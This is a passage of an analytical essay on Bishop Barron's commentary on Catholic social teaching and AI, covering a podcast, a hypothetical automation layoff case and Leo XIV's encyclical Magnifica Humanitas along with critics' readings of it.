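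They do show how the episode divided its time. Roughly the first 15 minutes covered the basics of Catholic social teaching, with a segment each on human dignity, the common good, solidarity and subsidiarity. The common good is the set of social conditions that lets people flourish, together and individually. Solidarity is the commitment to treat the good of others as one's own responsibility. Subsidiarity is the preference for local decisions, which Umbrello had stressed two months earlier.

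These are the standard meanings, and Barron may have worded them differently. Not all of these names come from Leo XIII. Pius XI gave subsidiarity its classic statement in 1931, in an encyclical for the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Chapter two of the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) also lists the common good, solidarity and subsidiarity as principles, and adds the universal destination of goods and social justice. The podcast has no separate segment on either of these additions, although Barron had stressed the universal destination of goods in May.

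The segment on sin ran for about three and a half minutes, longer than any of the four on the principles. Catholic social thinkers often argue that a plan for a just economy can fail because of sin, since the owners, officials and unions running it may be greedy or lie to themselves. It is unclear from the notes whether Barron made this point.

The segment on the significance of the name lasted less than a minute, and AI then took up about 25 minutes. Word on Fire lists discussions of what AI is, humanity and the machine, and "limiting principles", followed by virtual reality and artificial companions, jobs, and art. The part on jobs lasted about five minutes. The notes link to a March 2023 Forbes article on a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would eliminate or degrade 300 million jobs, so the forecast, by then more than two years old, probably came up.

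By July 2025, Barron had taken part in a long public conversation that covered the pope's name alongside AI. It would be wrong to say he had ignored the connection or to quote the show notes as his opinion of it.

### The podcast on optional work

The podcast returned to the subject of work on 12 January 2026 with Word on Fire's *The Dangers of Life Becoming Too Easy* (2026). The episode starts from a remark by the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein on Joe Rogan's show. Weinstein, who professes no religion, thought two changes were threatening the meaning of human life: people had separated sex from having children, and AI and robotics might make having a job entirely optional. According to the introduction, wanting both changes is rational by secular standards, since children and jobs are hard work, but this raises the question of whether people would lose something essential.

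About half of the episode dealt with work and technology. The topics in Word on Fire's notes include whether AI can replace human genius, limits on using it, and why technology cannot create heaven on earth now. Leo XIII addressed the last of these when he wrote that anyone who promises hard-pressed people "undisturbed repose, and constant enjoyment" is deluding them, and that no human effort will remove suffering from life. He had political agitators in mind, but some promises about AI sound similar.

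Another heading, "The necessity of work in giving a gift", recalls Barron's advice to the graduates eight months earlier that people must give away what they have received. The connection is probably that work is one of the main ways people do something for others, so a person who never needs to work could lose that as well as a salary. This is an inference from a heading and a speech, and Barron may have argued it differently.

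### A firm that replaces most of its staff

The following case is the writer's application of the principles, not Barron's. Suppose an insurance company employs 200 people to process claims and finds that an AI system can do most of the work. It plans to keep 30 and dismiss 170. Each employee costs $60,000 a year and the system $1.2 million, so the company would save $9 million a year.

Human dignity rules out some ways of dismissing the staff. The managers may not lie to them about the plan, for example by having them train the system while promising that their jobs are safe. They also may not withhold wages they owe, which Leo XIII called a crime that cries to heaven. But dignity does not forbid the dismissals themselves, because people have the same dignity with or without this job.

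The common good requires the managers to consider everyone the decision affects. The 170 employees lose their pay, and their town may lose its largest employer. Customers may get their claims paid in an hour instead of a month. If competitors have already automated, refusing to do so could eventually eliminate all 200 jobs. A decision based on profit alone fails this test, but the principle provides no way to weigh a cheaper policy for thousands of customers against one clerk's job, so two conscientious managers could disagree. Leo XIV later went somewhat further in his encyclical, writing that greater profits "cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* (2026).

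Solidarity means that the company is still responsible for the 170 workers after they leave. It could give them six months' pay, which would cost $5.1 million, a little over half of the first year's savings. It could also retrain some of them, or spread the change over several years so that retirements account for some of the job cuts. A company that can afford all this and does none of it has violated the principle. Whether six or twelve months' pay is enough is a practical judgement.

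Under subsidiarity, claims staff should have a say in which tasks are automated, since they know which cases need a person. The principle also weighs against a ministry in the capital deciding this for every insurer. But one company cannot find new work for a whole region. If hundreds of insurers dismiss most of their staff in the same year, Leo XIII's condition for state action, harm that nothing else can prevent, looks much easier to meet, though the principle does not specify how many dismissals would be enough.

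Under the universal destination of goods, the owners may not do whatever they like with the $9 million just because it is theirs. Their duty is stronger in Barron's wording of Leo XIII than in the text of *Rerum Novarum*. In Barron's wording, whatever the owners do not need already belongs to the poor, whereas under the encyclical they normally owe it in charity, and the dismissed clerks could not sue for a share. Neither version requires the owners to give the money to these clerks rather than to poorer people elsewhere.

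Suppose the company pays all 170 their full salaries for life. The savings wouldn't cover their pay, which comes to more than $9 million, but a richer company might be able to afford it. Most of the complaints in *Rerum Novarum* would no longer apply, because nobody would be poor or have lost wages. The worry in the January podcast that people need work as well as an income would remain. Leo XIII gives it some support, writing that even if human beings had never sinned, they would not have been wholly idle, and that work would have been their free choice and delight. But that passage also makes optional work sound more like Eden than a disaster. Someone with a salary for life can still raise children, look after a sick neighbour or build boats. Under the principles, a good life includes doing things for other people, but they don't settle whether it has to include a job.

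## Barron's reading of the encyclical Magnifica Humanitas

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). It is 85 pages long, according to Zeale's *5 things to know about Magnifica Humanitas*, and has five chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. The first two chapters mainly explain the principles of Catholic social teaching and how it has developed since Leo XIII. The encyclical also covers the governance of AI, transhumanism, work and weapons.

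Leo presented the letter in person, which no pope had done with an encyclical before. He had invited Chris Olah, an atheist and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to give his views on it. *Pope Leo Makes His Case for Authentic Humanism* (2026), by the Catholic commentator Raymond de Souza, reports that Olah said it was important to have "earnest, thoughtful critics" outside the industry's commercial incentives. The invitation is in slight tension with paragraph 5, where Leo raises the problem of technological power in private hands. But Olah was closer to conceding the pope's point than disputing it, since he said outsiders can see things the people building AI cannot.

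### Babel, Jerusalem and disarmed machines

Leo opens by saying that humanity must choose between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and human beings live together. He develops this choice in paragraphs 7 to 10 with two Old Testament stories. In Genesis, people who share one language start building a city and a tower that will reach the heavens, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court goes to Jerusalem and organises its people to rebuild the city walls.

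Both stories are about construction, so Leo isn't asking people to choose whether to build. He calls scientific discoveries "talents entrusted to humanity", in a passage that Word on Fire's *Rebuilding Brick by Brick* quotes. The phrase alludes to a parable in Matthew's Gospel in which a master leaves money with his servants and punishes the one who buries his share. By that comparison, refusing a useful technology out of fear could be a fault. Leo also writes in paragraph 9 that technology is "never neutral", as Francis argued in his 2024 peace message, so engineers cannot claim that they only supply tools.

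His view of work follows from the same concern. "Work is not simply an instrument," he writes in a passage quoted by Michigan Public. He wants the economic order to remain subordinate to human dignity and the common good.

The word "disarmed" attracted the most attention. At the presentation, Leo compared AI with nuclear technology. He said that the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament and that AI must likewise be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion, and death", according to the transcript in WNYC's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*. He said he had deliberately chosen a strong word to get attention. To disarm AI means "preventing it from dominating humanity", in a line quoted by the Diocese of Palm Beach's *Magnificus Encyclicus* (2026). Leo did not mean that people should give AI up.

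The comparison with nuclear weapons holds only partly. Inspectors can count warheads, and a country can dismantle them and keep its nuclear power stations. With AI there is often no separate weapon to remove, because the same model can find a flaw in a hospital's software for someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to attack it. Leo seems to have recognized this, since he spoke of freeing AI from certain "logics" rather than destroying any particular system. That makes his demand much broader than a ban on autonomous weapons, but also makes it harder to tell when anyone has met it.

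### Barron's essay

Barron (2026) responded six days after the encyclical's publication with *Pope Leo sees the AI age clearly*, an essay for Fox News. He began by saying that most people remember Paul VI's *Humanae vitae* (1968) only as the birth control encyclical and Francis's *Laudato Si'* (2015) only as the global warming one. He was "a bit afraid" that *Magnifica Humanitas* would likewise become the AI encyclical. He thought Leo discussed AI with remarkable insight, but that the letter contained much more.

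Barron suggested that the title is the best guide to the text. The "master motif", in his view, is the nobility of the human being, and he placed the letter in a line of Catholic documents on that subject, from the Second Vatican Council to *Dignitas infinita* (2024). He said Francis composed *Dignitas infinita*, but the Vatican's doctrinal department issued it as a declaration with Francis's approval, as it did with *Antiqua et Nova* a few months later. This does not affect Barron's argument.

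According to Barron, Leo finds human beings magnificent because God made them in his image and, by becoming a man in Jesus (the Incarnation), raised them to share in his own life. Barron therefore called the letter's outlook "a deeply theological and Christological humanism", as opposed to a secular one. "Christological" here means that what a human being is depends on who Christ is.

He then adopted the contrast between Babel and Nehemiah. The tower came from "imperialistic hubris" and left God out, while Nehemiah's wall depended on different parts of Israelite society working together for God's glory. Barron wrote that AI can have a Babel quality, meaning a tendency towards manipulation, domination and the reduction of all communication to one digital language. He added that Leo believes these "marvels" can also serve human dignity and community if people use them rightly.

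That last phrase is a little weaker than the encyclical. If technology is never neutral, good use is only part of what matters, because some systems may tend towards a bad result whoever uses them. A feed designed to keep teenagers watching will tend to do so even in a loving household. But Barron probably doesn't disagree with Leo about this, since he also wrote of AI's "tendency" towards domination, and a neutral tool would have no such tendency.

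### Is it "the AI encyclical"?

The text gives Barron's worry considerable support. Its subtitle, "On safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", presents the person as the subject and AI as the circumstance. Two of the five chapters would be useful to a reader who knew nothing about AI. Zeale reached much the same conclusion, calling the label "not wrong" but "incomplete".

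*Laudato Si'* is a better precedent for Barron's purpose than *Humanae vitae*. The Vatican's own English subtitle for *Humanae vitae* is "On the Regulation of Birth", so its popular nickname is hardly a distortion. In *Laudato Si'*, Francis devoted a large part of the text to the way modern societies treat the world, and people, as material for technical control. He also warned that new technologies give people with the knowledge and money to use them dominance over everyone else. Readers who saw it as an encyclical about climate change could easily have missed this theme, but Leo took it up. His line "Never has humanity had so much power over itself", which Bishop John Dolan of Phoenix picked out, is nearly word for word from *Laudato Si'*.

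The label "AI encyclical" has stuck all the same. The National Catholic Reporter still used it three months after publication, in the headline of McLellan's *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (2026). Even the headline of Barron's essay, which may not be his own, begins with the pope seeing "the AI age clearly". The nickname has probably helped the letter. McLellan reported that the letter was still gaining ground among technology leaders and policymakers, few of whom would probably have opened an encyclical billed as being about the grandeur of the human person.

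A more serious difficulty comes in paragraph 17, where Leo writes that AI challenges the categories of social doctrine from within. If he is right, AI changes the meaning of the doctrine's other subjects, such as war, work and the family.

Subsidiarity shows how this could happen (the example is not Leo's). The principle assumes that a parish, a school board and a national ministry each bring their own judgement to a question. If all three ask the same AI model and usually follow its advice, they still formally make the decisions, but much of the deciding has moved to whoever trained the model. A rule that sends decisions back to the school board would not fix this.

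Barron is right that AI is not the encyclical's only theme and that its argument starts from human dignity. But the AI passages could not be removed without significant loss, and Barron's warning does not go so far as to say they could. He wrote that Leo's worry about the "new things" of today includes AI "especially".

### How Christian is the humanism?

De Souza agreed with Barron that Leo does not offer "merely secular humanism", but he thought the letter's stress fell "more on humanism than Christian revelation". In his account, Leo has concluded that people in a technological culture no longer understand what a human being is, so philosophy has to restore that understanding before theology is introduced. On this view, people who have lost any sense of human grandeur will not see why God would want to become human.

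De Souza supported this by comparing the letter's first lines with those of John Paul II's first encyclical, from 1979. John Paul began with Jesus Christ as the centre of the universe and of history. In Leo's first sentence, humanity is the grammatical subject, and God appears in a subordinate clause.

This is weak evidence. The 1979 encyclical was about Christ as redeemer, so naturally it began with him. A fairer comparison is John Paul's first social encyclical, *Laborem exercens*, which he wrote in 1981 for another anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. It begins with man earning his daily bread. Popes may simply start with human beings when they write about social questions.

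De Souza's better evidence comes from paragraphs 115 to 118, on transhumanism and posthumanism. Leo defines transhumanism as the use of technologies such as biomedicine, devices and algorithms to increase human performance. Radical posthumanists look forward to people, machines and the environment merging, and even to a new stage of evolution. Leo begins his reply with human limitations rather than the image of God. He argues that modern people treat illness, old age and vulnerability as defects to correct, although humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". He turns to faith only afterwards, and ends by suggesting that grace is the only way people can truly go beyond their nature.

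An unbeliever can follow the first part of that argument, but it may not persuade a transhumanist. Many people have become kinder or wiser through an illness, but almost none of them would refuse a cure for that reason. The word "often" implies that some limits only do harm, and the passages de Souza quotes give no way to tell which ones to keep. De Souza thought that all cultures know, without revelation, how essential limits are to being human, but at least some people have not been convinced. Several Tang emperors died from elixirs that were supposed to make them immortal.

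The theological part of the argument adds something that the philosophical part cannot. If God intends to raise human beings to a share in his own life, as Barron stressed, then Christianity, like transhumanism, promises that people will surpass their present condition. The two then disagree mainly about who brings this about and whether anyone can buy it. Barron's summary captures this better than de Souza's, but de Souza is more accurate about the order in which Leo presents his case. Once that order is clear, the two readings mostly fit together.

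The two readings lead to different advice for a Catholic explaining the letter to a colleague at a software company. De Souza's reading suggests starting with human limits and leaving Christ for later. In Barron's reading, leaving Christ for later risks giving the colleague the secular humanism that Barron says the pope does not present.

### Whether Babel and Nehemiah are opposites

In *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I*, published in the Jesuit magazine America, Cathleen Chopra-McGowan (2026) objected that Leo presents the stories of Babel and Nehemiah as moral opposites, while the biblical traditions "resist such neat binaries".

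A critic could draw many objections from Genesis and Nehemiah themselves. The builders of Babel cooperate very well to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered, and Genesis mentions no slaves, war or victims. Nehemiah works for an empire, and the Persian king appoints him governor and supplies the timber. Nehemiah tells the neighbouring peoples that they have no share in Jerusalem, and near the end of the book he beats some of the men who have married foreign women and pulls out their hair. His builders carry weapons while they work, which fits oddly with a call for disarmament.

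Some of this applies more to Barron than to Leo, because Barron added the word "imperialistic". He has a case, since Babel is the Hebrew name for Babylon and Genesis lists it among the first cities of a conquering king. But the story of the tower never mentions conquest, and the empire that plainly appears in Barron's two stories is the one paying for Nehemiah's wall. His point about cooperation has firm support in Nehemiah 3, which lists the families and trades that each repaired a stretch of wall, often the one opposite their own houses.

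Leo and Barron could reply that they are following an old Christian way of reading these places. Augustine, the fifth-century bishop whose rule Leo's religious order follows, described two cities, Babylon and Jerusalem, built by two kinds of love. The Diocese of Palm Beach found it interesting that Leo did not use another of Augustine's pairings, in which the gift of languages at Pentecost heals the confusion of Babel. Pentecost would have suited Barron's Christological reading better, because the unity there is given by God rather than built by people. It would also have been timely, since the letter came out the day after the feast. Leorather chose Nehemiah, a story about human effort, which gives de Souza some support.

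The stories still work as images despite the objection, but they are less useful for sorting actual projects. Most AI companies describe their work as a cooperative effort for everyone's benefit, and several believe they must hurry because of dangerous rivals, so their founders could easily see themselves as Nehemiah. Barron's description offers two tests: whether a project is for God's glory, and whether it strengthens human dignity and community. A secular company automatically fails the first, yet Barron thinks AI can be a force for good, so the second must be the deciding test. That test is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the stories of the tower and the wall.

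### Power, policy and war

Barron's framework concerns what human beings are and what AI may do to them. This does not mean he rejects Leo's more political claims, such as the one about private power. But those claims need more than a framework, because someone has to say which powers a company should lose and who should take them away. Word on Fire's own article went slightly further by linking Nehemiah's rebuilding to solidarity and subsidiarity.

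Another American bishop, Dolan (2026), started from his local economy. The day after the encyclical was published, he wrote in *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ explores being human in the age of artificial intelligence* that AI was reshaping work, medicine, education and even relationships, and that this was nowhere more visible than in Arizona, with its semiconductor plants. Barron, who wrote for a national audience rather than a local one, began with popes and councils. Both bishops treat the letter as being about what it means to be human.

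Barron had taken a public position on war shortly before the encyclical appeared. President Trump and Leo had disagreed over the war with Iran, and on 20 April 2026 Barron wrote on X that the press had "ginned up" an absurd war between the two men. He argued that the way past it was in paragraph 2309 of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, as del Guidice reported in *Bishop Barron slams ‘absurd’ Trump-Pope ‘war’ narrative* (2026). That paragraph lists the conditions for a just war. The damage an aggressor inflicts must be lasting, grave and certain, other means must have failed, there must be a serious prospect of success, and the fighting must not cause worse evils than it removes. The paragraph leaves the judgement to those responsible for the common good, which in practice mostly means governments.

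Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* less than four weeks later. In it he wrote that people have "too often" used just war theory to justify any kind of war and that the theory is "now outdated". Reporters asked him about this on a flight to Spain in June because Vice President JD Vance had appealed to the theory in defending the war. Leo replied that there was "no just war there", according to OPB's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (2026).

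This is the sharpest tension between Barron's public statements and the encyclical, though Barron could not have known in April what Leo would publish in May. Barron's solution relied on just war theory, which the pope was about to call outdated, and left the verdict to governments, which Leo did not do in June. The two positions may be closer than they look, because Leo's answer on the plane still used the idea of a just war, even though he denied that this was one. He may object mainly to how politicians use the theory. If so, the Catechism's conditions still hold, and Leo's complaint is that governments are poor judges of their own wars.

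The disagreement matters for AI because both of Barron's steps assume that a responsible person has time to weigh the harm against the good. A commander who approves targets as fast as software proposes them may formally meet the conditions without making any judgment. Barron's May essay on the encyclical covered war among other subjects, according to Fox News. No later comment by him on the letter turned up.
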